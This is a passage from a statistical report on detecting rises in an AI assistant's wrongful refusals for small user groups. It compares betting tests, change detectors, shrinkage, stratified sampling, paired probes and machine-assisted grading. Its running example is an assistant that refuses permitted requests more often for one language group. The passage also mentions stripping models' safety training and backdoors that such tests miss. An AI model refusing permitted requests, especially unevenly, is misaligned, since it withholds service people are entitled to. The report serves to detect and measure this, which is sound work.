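*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for testing whether a model treats two groups equally. The method takes one prediction from each group at a time and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × (the difference between the two predictions). It starts the stake, λ, at zero and adjusts it based on earlier results. While the model treats the groups equally, the stakes stay small and the wealth fluctuates around 1, so this method loses much less before a change than the fixed bet in the running example.

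On credit, census and health insurance data, the researchers compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. Repeating a permutation test on each new batch without correcting for the repeated testing raised far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with each batch solved this problem but delayed detection. Betting kept to its intended error rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given rate of false alarms.

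In another experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. All the methods took longer to detect the unfairness than when the model was unfair from the start, but betting still did better than the corrected permutation test. The permutation test also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in a noticeable share of cases, because shuffling is valid only if early and late data are interchangeable. These results support using betting on data that drift, but they come from simple predictive models. The test also detects any difference between groups, even one that existed at launch.

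The most relevant experiments on language models are in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024). The test sends each prompt to an old and a new version of a model and scores both answers. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, places bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The operator can set a tolerance, which reduces every multiplier so that small changes don't build up wealth.

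Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open-weight models and tested whether they could detect the change from the toxicity of the models' answers. They made ten altered versions of each model and ran the test 48 times per version, with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts, typically hundreds, for versions further from the original. When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, false positives stayed below 5%. When the researchers compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translator, 100 prompts were enough to detect the difference in nearly every run.

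The tolerance worked less well. For one version of Llama 3 with additional training, the researchers set a tolerance slightly larger than the true change, so the test should have raised an alarm in at most 5% of runs. At two such settings, it raised an alarm in three of 24 runs. That can happen by chance, and the size of the true change was an estimate.

Most of the changes in these experiments were large and affected the whole model. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only with particular inputs. With general prompts, the test could likewise miss a change that affects only Tagalog speakers, but it might find the change with prompts from that group alone. At 50 conversations a week, collecting a few hundred such prompts takes over a month, unless the operator reuses stored requests or writes new ones.

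*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) also compares CUSUM charts for a whole population with charts for subgroups. The researchers simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, then raised the true risk for everyone or for one subgroup from patient 500 onwards. They set the charts to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients, a compromise between a permanent guarantee and an average run length. One chart tracked how often the model's predictions were right on average. Another tracked this separately for named subgroups and raised an alarm on the worst result, after adjusting for how much each subgroup's results normally vary.

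The subgroup chart could be faster when the decline was confined to a subgroup it tracked, and the average chart could be faster when the decline was widespread. A third chart, which tested for overconfident predictions in any subgroup, was consistently the most powerful, but it requires predicted probabilities and later outcomes, which an assistant's refusal log doesn't contain. The subgroups were also large, at 35% to 40% of patients. A hospital can collect 4,000 observations quickly, but the group in the running example would take 80 weeks to produce that many.

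Outside auditors often see even less than the operator. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested how quickly an auditor could decide whether models that predict income treat men and women within 5 percentage points of each other. The auditor could send up to 4,000 queries and stop early with a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. When the gap was about 17 points, an auditor who saw only the yes-or-no decisions used 191 queries on average and reached the right verdict in all 20 runs. When the gap was 9 points, the auditor used 2,349 queries on average, reached the right verdict in 15 runs and was unable to reach one in the other five.

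Access to the model's raw scores cut those averages to 77 and 708 queries. An operator whose assistant uses a safety filter could log the filter's danger scores as well as its refusals, and might then need fewer queries too. But a group with a higher average danger score isn't always refused more often. And when Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested for gaps among people who actually had high incomes, the raw scores gave no consistent advantage.

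The hardest case was a gap of 7.5 points among those high earners, close to the 5-point tolerance. The sequential auditor who saw only decisions reached the right verdict in four of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the rest. The paper contrasts this with a fixed-sample test that was right every time, but an error was very unlikely because that test used all 3,362 people in the pool from which the researchers had calculated the true gap. The sequential result is still a warning that a test needs many more observations when the decline is only slightly larger than the operator is willing to tolerate. The auditor's stopping limits were also practical choices, without the proven error rates of a betting test.

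### What if the baseline is wrong?

The false-alarm guarantee in the running example depends on a normal refusal rate of 4% or less. Suppose the operator estimated that rate from eight weeks of data, with 16 refusals in 400 conversations. The Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%. If the true rate had been 6% all along, the chance of ever raising a false alarm could be as high as 35%, instead of 5%. If the true rate is above about 7.3%, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average, so an alarm is certain eventually.

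The cautious solution is to bet against the upper end of the range. With a baseline of 6%, a refusal multiplies the wealth by only 2, and the alarm comes about 119 conversations after the rise to 12%, instead of 54. The methods of Shin and colleagues also allow for a range of normal behaviour. To illustrate this, Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that the team's average was −1 or worse before the change and looking for an improvement to above +1. With a limit that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

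Another solution is to compare the small group with everyone else at the same time, as Chugg and colleagues do. This needs no historical baseline and, like the formula for uneven degradation, cancels out changes that affect everyone equally. However, it needs more data. In the running example, the operator would pair each conversation from the small group with one from another group, and would need at least 134 pairs even with the largest stake the method allows. If the groups already differed at launch, the operator would also have to set a tolerance at least as large as that gap. Where the old version of the assistant is still available, the cleanest comparison is probably to send the same requests to both versions, as Richter and colleagues do.

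Repeated requests cause a related problem. Ville's inequality holds only if each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, and Xie points out that an assistant's conversations depend on one another. Someone who gets a wrongful refusal may ask again. Three refusals of the same question multiply the wealth by 27, which is enough to raise an alarm for a single group even if the assistant hasn't changed. Grading at most one conversation per user in each period would reduce this problem, but it would also discard some data.

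### Tiny groups

Sequential testing uses the available data efficiently, but it is still slow for groups that supply little. A group that supplies ten conversations a week would take more than five weeks to provide the 54 needed to detect a rise from 4% to 12%, and nearly 11 weeks to provide 108. Chugg and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that halving the difference roughly quadruples the observations needed for any sequential test of this kind, whatever betting strategy it uses, as it does with fixed samples.

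As with an ordinary test, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a small group is fine. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives an example from an audit of simulated clinical models. The largest difference in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points. *KAISEN* recommends printing the smallest detectable difference next to every result.

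*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. When its method finds no drift, it also reports how much drift could remain undetected. An operator could do this for a sequential test too. For example, if a test with a limit of 400 starts at an update and raises no alarm for four weeks, it would probably have detected a lasting rise in the small group's refusals to 12%, but probably not a rise to 8%.

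### Watching many groups

To correct for testing 20 groups, the alarm limit rises from 20 to 400. This doubles the number of conversations needed in the running example, from 54 to 108, because the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20. Feng and colleagues also note that each subgroup needs its own baseline data before monitoring can start, which may delay deployment.

Operators who monitor multiple groups often want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported declines that are not real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite average run length can limit this rate for every possible moment of reporting. Suppose no group has changed and the operator reports at the first alarm. Every decline in that report is false, and raising the alarm limit only delays the report.

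Their alternative is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call error over patience. If an operator keeps this measure at or below 0.1% per week, the false discovery rate is at most 5% for any stopping rule that lasts 50 weeks on average. Their main method also lowers the limit for each group when several groups show strong evidence of decline together. This would help after an update that harmed five language groups at once, but not when only one group declines.

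Stricter control of false discoveries is possible, but it may work poorly for a long-running service. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), such methods can be slow to detect a late change, because the alarm limit has risen a long way by then. With an AI assistant, the harmful update might not come until the second year.

### Alarm limits that didn't transfer

Roy and colleagues also tested a CUSUM monitor, which tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. They simulated each of 16 diseases three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, the monitor estimated the normal gap and its variation from eight baseline windows of 1,200 patients. From window 20, they made the model miss more and more cases among patients with Medicaid or no insurance. They set the alarm limit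 at four, six or eight times the baseline standard deviation.

| Alarm limit | Changes detected | False alarms | Average run length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 11 | 52 windows |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from patients generated with one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. This difference isn't visible in the totals, which look like an ordinary trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. The seed with most of the missed changes had produced a noisier baseline, so the rule set a higher limit for the patients in whom the change was harder to see. An operator who had tuned the monitor on one simulated population would have got quite different results on the next. Three seeds are too few to show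 how often this happens, and the data are synthetic, but the mechanism would work the same way with real data.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected only six of 18 conversations with a deliberate decline in Llama 3 70B and one of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 in Llama and 16 in Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in six of the 12 Llama conversations without a decline and three of the 12 for Gemma.

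Betting tests avoid part of this problem, because a limit of 20 or 400 follows from the chosen error rate and needs no tuning, but the assumed baseline may still not hold in a new setting. The CUSUM limit of 70 gives the small group about one false alarm a year if its normal refusal rate is 4%, but about one every nine weeks if that rate is actually 6%. Roy and colleagues advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, calibrating the limit on data from the population where the system is in use, and recalibrating when that population changes. For an assistant, recalibration needs careful timing, because if the operator automatically estimates a new baseline after every update, any decline the update caused will be included in that baseline and the monitor will not detect it.

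## Third approach: collect more data from the groups that lack them

Shrinkage and sequential testing both work with the 50 conversations a week that the operator already grades from the small group. The operator could also grade more of that group's conversations. Suppose the assistant in the running example handles a million conversations a week. The small group sends 1% of them, about 10,000, but the operator grades only 50 of these because it draws its weekly sample of 5,000 at random from all traffic. The group's ungraded conversations would be plenty to measure how well the assistant serves it.

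Grading 500 of the group's conversations a week instead of 50 cuts the standard error at the 4% baseline rate from 2.8 points to 0.9. Comparing one week with the next would then detect the jump to 12% more than 99% of the time, up from roughly 30%. After the correction for testing 20 groups, it would still detect the jump about 95% of the time. With the change detector that allows one false alarm a year across 20 groups, the average delay falls from nearly two and a half weeks to a little over two days, even after the operator raises the alarm limit tenfold to account for the faster flow of data. Unlike shrinkage, collecting more data requires no assumption about how much the groups resemble one another.

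This approach adds 450 grades a week to the existing 5,000, a 9% increase. If a person takes five minutes to grade a conversation, the extra grading takes 37.5 hours a week, about one full-time job.

A large store of ungraded traffic also lets the operator pick 500 conversations from 500 different people, so that a few heavy users don't dominate the sample. If the operator has kept older conversations, graders can check past weeks too. When complaints arrive in week 11, for example, they can read 500 of the group's conversations from week 8 and 500 from week 10, and find out within days whether the refusal rate rose.

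### Stratified sampling and weights

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The sample sizes need not match the groups' shares of the traffic. The overall average then needs weights:

overall rate = Σ (N_g / N) × y_g

Here N_g is the number of conversations group g sends, N is the total, and y_g is the wrongful refusal rate among the group's graded conversations. Suppose the operator grades 500 conversations from the small group and 4,500 from everyone else, and the rates are 12% and 4%. The graded sample contains 60 + 180 = 240 wrongful refusals, or 4.8%. Because the small group sends only 1% of all conversations, the correct weighted rate is 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 4% = 4.08%. An operator who forgot the weights would see the overall rate jump in the week the extra grading began.

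How the operator should divide a fixed number of grades among groups depends on what it wants to estimate. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) starts from a rule that Neyman published in 1934. For the most precise overall average, each group's sample should be proportional to N_g × S_g, where N_g is the group's size and S_g is the standard deviation of its results. When every group has a refusal rate of 4%, this gives the small group its usual 50 of the 5,000 grades. If the small group's rate jumps to 12%, its results vary more, but the rule still gives it only 82 grades, because an error in a group with 1% of the weight barely affects the average.

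The version for unequal costs is worse for some groups because it divides each group's share by the square root of the cost of a grade. If a grader who reads Tagalog costs four times as much as one who reads English, Tagalog speakers get about half as many grades as they otherwise would.

*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) studies objectives that protect individual groups. One is to make the least precise group's estimate as precise as possible. Each group's sample should then be proportional to the variance of its results, whatever its share of the traffic. With equal rates, all 20 groups get 250 grades. After the jump, the small group should get about 630 and each of the others about 230, which gives every group a standard error of 1.3 points. This objective protects the group measured least precisely, which may not be the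 group served worst. For refusal rates below 50%, the two tend to coincide because a higher rate has a higher variance.

The table shows what different allocations do when every group's rate is 4% and the other 19 groups are equally large.

| Allocation of 5,000 grades | Small group's grades | Small group's standard error | Each other group's standard error | Overall standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
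| In proportion to traffic | 50 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points | 0.28 points |
| Equal | 250 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.28 points |
| Extra grades for the small group | 500 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 0.29 points |

So the operator could reach 500 without buying more grades by moving about 24 a week from each of the other groups. This works because only one group is small. If one group supplied 81% of the traffic and the other 19 supplied 1% each, grading the same number from each group would raise the standard error of the overall figure from 0.28 points to 1.0. The operator would then have to decide how much overall precision to give up.

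### Spending grades where a group looks worst

The best allocation depends on the groups' current refusal rates, which the operator learns only by grading. Adaptive sampling therefore works in rounds, using the results so far to choose what to grade next.

The obvious way to do this is to grade a small pilot sample from each group, estimate the variances and allocate the remaining grades accordingly, but this can fail badly. A group with a true refusal rate of 12% has a 28% chance of no refusals in its first ten conversations. Its estimated variance is then zero, and it gets no more grades. In tests on a set of online comments, Morikawa and colleagues found that such rules could have more than ten times the squared error of better ones when the pilot was small.

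Their own method draws a plausible variance for each group at random, from the range that the data still allow, and then collects the next grade from the group where it would help most if the draws were correct. Groups with few grades have a wide range, so the method sometimes draws a high variance for them and collects another grade. On the same comments, the method's squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation, a modest gain over a rule that needs no pilot. Aznag and colleagues use the highest plausible variance instead of a random draw. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, a minimum share of the sampling budget for every combination of policy and group.

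These methods aim for precise estimates. An operator may instead want to find the group that the system serves worst, especially when groups are combinations of attributes and there are too many to test. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) proposed an early method for this. The method measures a few subgroups, fits a statistical model that predicts performance in the others, and next measures the subgroup that seems most likely to perform worse than any measured so far. The model assumes that similar subgroups perform similarly, so it borrows information across subgroups as shrinkage does, but only to guide the search.

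Ha tested the method on models that predict income and bicycle rentals. The method found the worst subgroup for the income model after about 100 subgroup measurements, and for the bicycle model after 50 to 70. Random and exhaustive search needed many more measurements. If each measurement needs 50 labelled cases, 100 measurements use 5,000, the entire weekly budget of the running example. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show how quickly the method would detect that a different subgroup had become the worst.

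Later work has extended active selection to language models. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap in AUC between two groups. The method trains two small models that match the answers seen so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models differ most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

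| System audited | Permitted error in the AUC gap | Queries, active selection | Queries, stratified sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity classifier, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are much smaller for the commercial model, whose gap between men and women was already small. For the first 100 to 120 queries to that model, active selection was less accurate than the simpler methods. Active selection also reduces only the number of queries, not the amount of grading, because Hartmann and colleagues already had correct answers for about 50,000 texts in each test. This suits an outside auditor who pays for each query and has a labelled collection. The operator in the running example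 can query its own assistant cheaply but has to pay for every grade.

Other adaptive methods only look for failures. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which had 824 possible trials, the best adaptive strategy used 50 trials to find 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of 50 could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 24.9%. With 700 trials, the figures were above 99% and about 81%. Engineers can work on fixing the failures found this way, but they can't use the list as a failure rate, because the strategy chose trials that were likely to fail.

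### The worst result is partly bad luck

Picking the worst of several results biases the estimate, because a group can look worst partly by chance. Suppose all 20 groups have a true refusal rate of 4% and the operator grades 50 conversations from each. On average, the worst-looking group will appear to have a rate of about 10%. With 250 conversations per group, it will still appear to have a rate of about 6.5%.

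After picking a group, the operator can correct this bias by grading new conversations from it and estimating the rate from those alone. Bad luck in the first sample doesn't affect the second, so if the true rate is 4%, the new estimate will be 4% on average. The operator can use ungraded conversations from the same week instead of waiting for new traffic. Ha's experiments didn't test for this bias, because they used the same test records to calculate both the search results and the "true" worst subgroup, however few records a subgroup had.

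Adaptive sampling can also err in the opposite direction. If a group looks fine after a lucky pilot and the operator stops grading it, its estimate stays too low, whereas a group that looked bad by chance would be graded further and its estimate corrected. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) let pilot grades decide where to grade next and then reused those grades in the estimate. Across 19 question-answering systems, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An operator can avoid this too by leaving the pilot out of the final estimate, but then it pays for grades it doesn't use.

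### Paired probes

The operator can send paired probes instead of waiting for users to write. As in the biography experiment, each pair contains two versions of one question that differ only in the user's description or language style. The subject and difficulty are the same in both versions, so a difference in request mix can't create a false gap. The number of probes also doesn't depend on the group's size.

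Suppose the operator writes 200 borderline medical requests, all of which the rules allow, and sends each one twice, once in plain English and once in the style of the small group.

| | Plain version answered | Plain version refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group's version answered | 175 | 2 |
| Group's version refused | 11 | 12 |

The assistant refused 11.5% of the group's versions and 7% of the plain ones. In 187 of the 200 pairs, it refused both versions or neither, so those pairs don't show which version it refuses more. In 11 of the other 13, it refused only the group's version. If style made no difference, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 11 or more heads in 13 tosses is (78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192, or 1.1%. Treating the answers as two unrelated samples of 200 would give about 6%, and an operator with a 5% threshold would miss the difference.

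This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to compare an old and a new version of a model on the same questions. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, where accuracy is about 50% and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong. With the paired test, they confirmed a drop of only 0.79 points in the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B. The probability that chance would produce a drop that large was about 0.00002.

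The test works well even when an assistant's answers vary at random, because random changes go in both directions equally often. They add to the number of changed answers but don't bias the result. Kübler and colleagues also advise removing questions whose outcome is unlikely to change, and they cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions that did change. For probes about refusals, this means using borderline requests. The resulting refusal rates will be higher than in everyday use, so they aren't comparable with rates from live traffic.

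To measure uneven degradation and not just a gap, the operator sends both versions of each request to the old and new assistants. The informative requests are now those where the update changed whether the assistant refused one version but not the other. If the update caused new refusals of only the group's version for 11 requests and of only the plain version for 2, the calculation is the same as before.

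### What probes miss

Probe results depend on how the operator signals who the user is. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) changed the speaker's identity but kept the target of the humour the same. Refusals fell by 15.6 percentage points when the speaker was blind, and Claude's refusals rose by 20 points when the speaker was straight and the target was bisexual.

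Imitating a group's language is more natural than stating an identity, but harder to do well. Haq and Saldías drafted their dialect prompts with the help of a language model and checked them against linguistic references. They considered having native speakers write the prompts freely, but worried that this would also change the difficulty of the requests. So a probe that sounds more like a real user may match the original question less closely. One compromise is to have several speakers from the group rewrite each request, then average over the rewrites.

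Most probes also consist of a single message, while many real conversations are long and some assistants remember earlier ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests whether beliefs that a user expressed in an earlier chat make later answers more sycophantic. A probe from a new account would miss any such effect because it has no history. If members of one group tend to have longer histories, an update to the memory system could affect them more without changing any probe result.

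Simulated users can hold longer conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) evaluates seven ways of simulating users, including a model trained on real users' messages and commercial models playing a role such as a newly diagnosed diabetes patient. In *Recalling Too Well*, human raters found simulated science chats about as realistic as real ones. But the operator needs to reproduce the way a particular small group writes, and a chat can seem realistic without doing that.

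Finally, probes may take a different path through the system than users' messages do. During Claude's 2025 routing error, probes sent through Google's cloud service would almost certainly have missed the problem. Probes are therefore best for testing a suspected cause under controlled conditions. Live conversations are the only direct evidence of the responses the group receives.

### A few human grades and many machine grades

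A language model can grade all 10,000 of the group's weekly conversations for much less than human graders would charge, but its mistakes would affect the estimate. Its errors may also differ between groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that statistical tests on raw machine grades gave too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when the machine agreed with people almost perfectly.

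*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to correct for this. People grade a random sample of the conversations that the machine has graded, and the difference between the two sets of grades measures the machine's average error:

corrected rate = machine rate on all conversations + (human rate − machine rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the machine grades 2,000 of the small group's conversations and finds wrongful refusals in 9%. People grade 200 of these and find 22 wrongful refusals (11%), while the machine finds 16 (8%) in the same 200. The machine's rate is 3 percentage points too low in this sample, so the corrected rate for the group is 9% + 3% = 12%. If the people and the machine disagree on ten of the 200 conversations, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the human grades alone. The operator would need about 70% more human grades to get the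 same precision without the machine.

The correction works even if the machine grader is biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that each extra machine-graded example makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. But the human-graded sample has to come from the group being measured, because a correction based on all users could be wrong for a small group. The group still needs its own human grades, but fewer than it would without machine grading.

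A later version of the method multiplies the machine's contribution by a coefficient, which can be near zero if the machine is a poor guide. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive how much a group can gain with the best coefficient:

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

Here π is the share of the group's conversations that people grade, and R² is the share of the variation in human grades that the machine's signals explain within the group. A gain of 2 is equivalent to having twice as many human grades. If people grade a tenth of the conversations and R² is 0.5, the gain is 1.8. If the machine's signals don't distinguish good answers from bad ones in the group's language, R² is close to zero and the signals add almost nothing, even if they work well for other groups.

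Zhang and colleagues tested their own version on eight benchmarks and three models, with 50 to 200 labelled questions out of 500. Their signals included scores from Claude Opus 4.6, comparisons with other models' answers and each model's stated confidence. On average, their estimates were as accurate as labels alone would be with 5.5 times as many labels. Several existing variants did worse than the labels alone, including one that applies the machine's scores at full strength and was only 0.6 times as efficient as the labels alone.

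The figure of 5.5 measures how well the method recovers a model's accuracy on those 500 questions. But an operator wants to know how the assistant treats a group in general, and the week's conversations are only a sample of that. For this purpose the gain can't exceed 1/π, where π is the share of conversations with labels, so the limit is 2.5 when 200 of 500 have them. If the signals explain about 82% of the variation, as a gain of 5.5 on a fixed set would imply, the formula gives a gain of roughly 3.8 with 50 labels and 2.0 with 200.

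Liu and colleagues found that a simpler method gives most of the benefit. They sorted answers into ten bins by machine score, drew human-graded samples in proportion to the size of each bin, and applied the usual weights for a stratified sample. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For the small group, the operator would sort its conversations by the machine's estimate of how likely each is to contain a wrongful refusal. The method avoids fitting a coefficient to a small number of human grades, which can add noise.

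*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that machine grades are worth using if their squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Its software doesn't calculate anything from fewer than 15 human grades, but 15 is far too few for rare events. If 4% of conversations contain a wrongful refusal, a sample of 15 will contain none more than half the time, and the operator then can't tell how often the machine misses them.

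Combining machine grades with adaptive sampling is harder. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods of this kind assume that the choice of what to grade doesn't depend on earlier results, though some recent extensions relax this assumption. Until those extensions are better tested, an operator would do better to fix the sizes of the human-graded samples at the start of each week.

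### Cost, privacy and groups with little traffic

Extra grading is affordable for one group but less so for many. Giving all 20 groups 500 grades a week would take 10,000 grades, twice the current budget, and halving the standard errors again would take 40,000. Qualified graders may also be scarce for the languages with few users. Machine grading lowers the cost but doesn't eliminate it. Outside auditors can share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors with different sets of test questions exchange summary statistics, so that each gets an estimate based on all the sets while paying only for its own.

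The privacy objection is more serious. In the running example, graders would read 5% of the small group's conversations and about 0.45% of everyone else's, so each of the group's conversations would be about 11 times as likely to be read. Some small groups have good reason to fear that attention, and a person is easier to recognise in a small group, even without a name. Hartmann and colleagues point out that large audits can conflict with the duty to minimise data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

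An operator can reduce the intrusion by asking permission, removing personal details before grading and stopping once it has enough data. With machine grading, people also read fewer conversations, though the system still processes all of them. Paired probes intrude least, because they use no one's messages. It seems reasonable to run probes continuously and to read extra conversations only when a probe, a complaint or a sequential test gives a reason to. The operator will then take longer to notice a decline that probes can't reproduce.

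Some groups are too small to measure precisely even if the operator grades every conversation they send. For a group that sends 80 conversations a week, the standard error at a 4% refusal rate is still 2.2 points. The operator knows how the assistant handled those 80 conversations, but can only roughly estimate how it would handle the next 80.

van Breugel and colleagues propose synthetic test data for such cases. They train a generative model on all the real test data, use it to create extra cases for the small group, and measure performance on those. In their tests on tables of records, this gave more accurate estimates for minority groups than the real data alone. But the generative model also supplies the correct answer for each invented case, partly from patterns it has learned in other groups. Where the small group differs from the others in some way that the real data barely show,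 the synthetic cases will miss it. For an assistant, paying members of the group to write realistic requests and then grading the answers would avoid that problem, and a few hundred requests could be reused after every update.

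## Where the three approaches give different answers

No published study appears to compare shrinkage, sequential testing and audit sampling on the same groups of users. The closest studies compare two of them, on simulated data or hospital records. Most of the conclusions below therefore come from calculations on three versions of the running example: the small group declines alone, all groups decline together, or several related groups decline slowly.

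The settings are the same as before. The shrinkage estimate starts from a refusal rate of 4%, with the weight of 100 conversations. The change detector is set to detect a rise from 4% to 12%, and its alarm limit allows one false alarm a year across 20 groups of this size. Groups that supply more data need a proportionally higher limit. With audit sampling, the operator grades 500 of a group's conversations a week instead of 50.

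### One small group declines alone

If the operator is already grading 500 of the small group's conversations a week, audit sampling detects the jump first, in a little over two days. With the usual 50 graded conversations a week, the shrinkage alarm based on probabilities seems faster than the change detector. It has a 56% chance of going off in week 9, while the change detector takes 2.4 weeks on average. But across 20 such groups, the shrinkage alarm goes off falsely every few weeks.

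For a fair comparison, both methods should give about one false alarm a year. Suppose the shrinkage alarm goes off when the estimate from a single week reaches 8%. That requires eight refusals in 50 conversations, because (4 + 8) / (100 + 50) = 8%. At the normal rate, a group has eight or more refusals in 0.08% of weeks, so 20 groups produce one false alarm every 15 months. If a group's refusal rate rises to 12%, it has eight or more refusals in 25% of weeks, so the alarm takes four weeks on average. The change detector is faster because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. A hierarchical model that treats changes as lasting would reduce this difference.

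Shrinkage also understates the decline. Its estimate for a typical week 9 is 6.7%, which implies 2.7 points of uneven degradation instead of 8. The data that trigger a quick alarm from the change detector overstate the decline, because an alarm after 50 conversations requires at least ten refusals, a rate of 20%. An audit sample of 500 gives about 12%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, discuss the same problem in monitoring more than 6,000 US dialysis facilities. In their illustration, shrinkage keeps 80% of a facility's observed difference from the average. By their formulas, this makes estimates more accurate for facilities within 1.5 standard deviations of the average and less accurate for the others. At three standard deviations, the expected squared error is twice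 that without shrinkage. They argue that a lower average error matters little when the goal is to find extreme cases, but they also warn that separate tests tend to flag large facilities for differences too small to matter.

### All groups decline together

Suppose the update in week 9 raises every group's refusal rate from 4% to 12%, so no group degrades more than another. A change detector run on all 5,000 graded conversations needs only about 220 of them to detect the increase, so it goes off within a day. The same detector would miss the small group's decline if no other group declined.

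Separate detectors raise 20 alarms for a single cause, the update. The larger groups each supply about 260 graded conversations a week, and their alarms come after about four days. The small group's alarm comes nearly two weeks later, and until then the operator might think that the update had not affected that group. Each alarm correctly indicates that a group's results got worse, but none is evidence that the update affected some groups more than others. A betting test on the difference between a group and everyone else would usually raise no alarm.

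Shared trends have caused sequential tests to give wrong results in practice. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how researchers tried out weekly tests on an older childhood vaccine that they expected to cause more seizures than its replacement. The older vaccine appeared safer instead. The researchers then found a strong trend in recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved.

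The accuracy of shrinkage depends on whether the model updates the shared mean. If it does, the mean and the small group's estimate both move to 12%, and the estimate's standard error is about 1.5 points instead of 4.6. If the operator keeps the mean at 4%, the small group's estimate is 6.7% and each larger group's is 9.8%. The small group would then seem to be served 3 points better than the rest only because it has less data.

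Grading more responses for the small group would correctly show a rate of 12% but add little. Without the other groups' results, it could also make a shared decline look uneven.

### Several related groups decline slowly

In the last version, five of the 20 groups use related languages, and each supplies 50 graded conversations a week. Their refusal rates rise by one percentage point a week, from 4% in week 8 to 12% in week 16.

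The change detector's bet gains on average only when the rate is above 7.3%, so the detector starts to accumulate evidence in week 12. The table shows the logarithm of the wealth if refusals exactly match the true rate each week. This value must reach 7.2 for an alarm in one group. It must reach 8.9 for an alarm on the five groups' combined data, because those data arrive five times as fast.

| Week | True rate | One group | Five groups combined |
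| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 8% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 9% | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 14 | 10% | 3.0 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 11% | 5.1 | alarm already raised |
| 16 | 12% | 7.9 | alarm already raised |

A typical group's own detector goes off near the end of week 16, while the combined detector goes off near the start of week 14. The combined detector's advantage is smaller than this gap, because the first of the five separate alarms would probably go off a week or two earlier than the typical one by chance.

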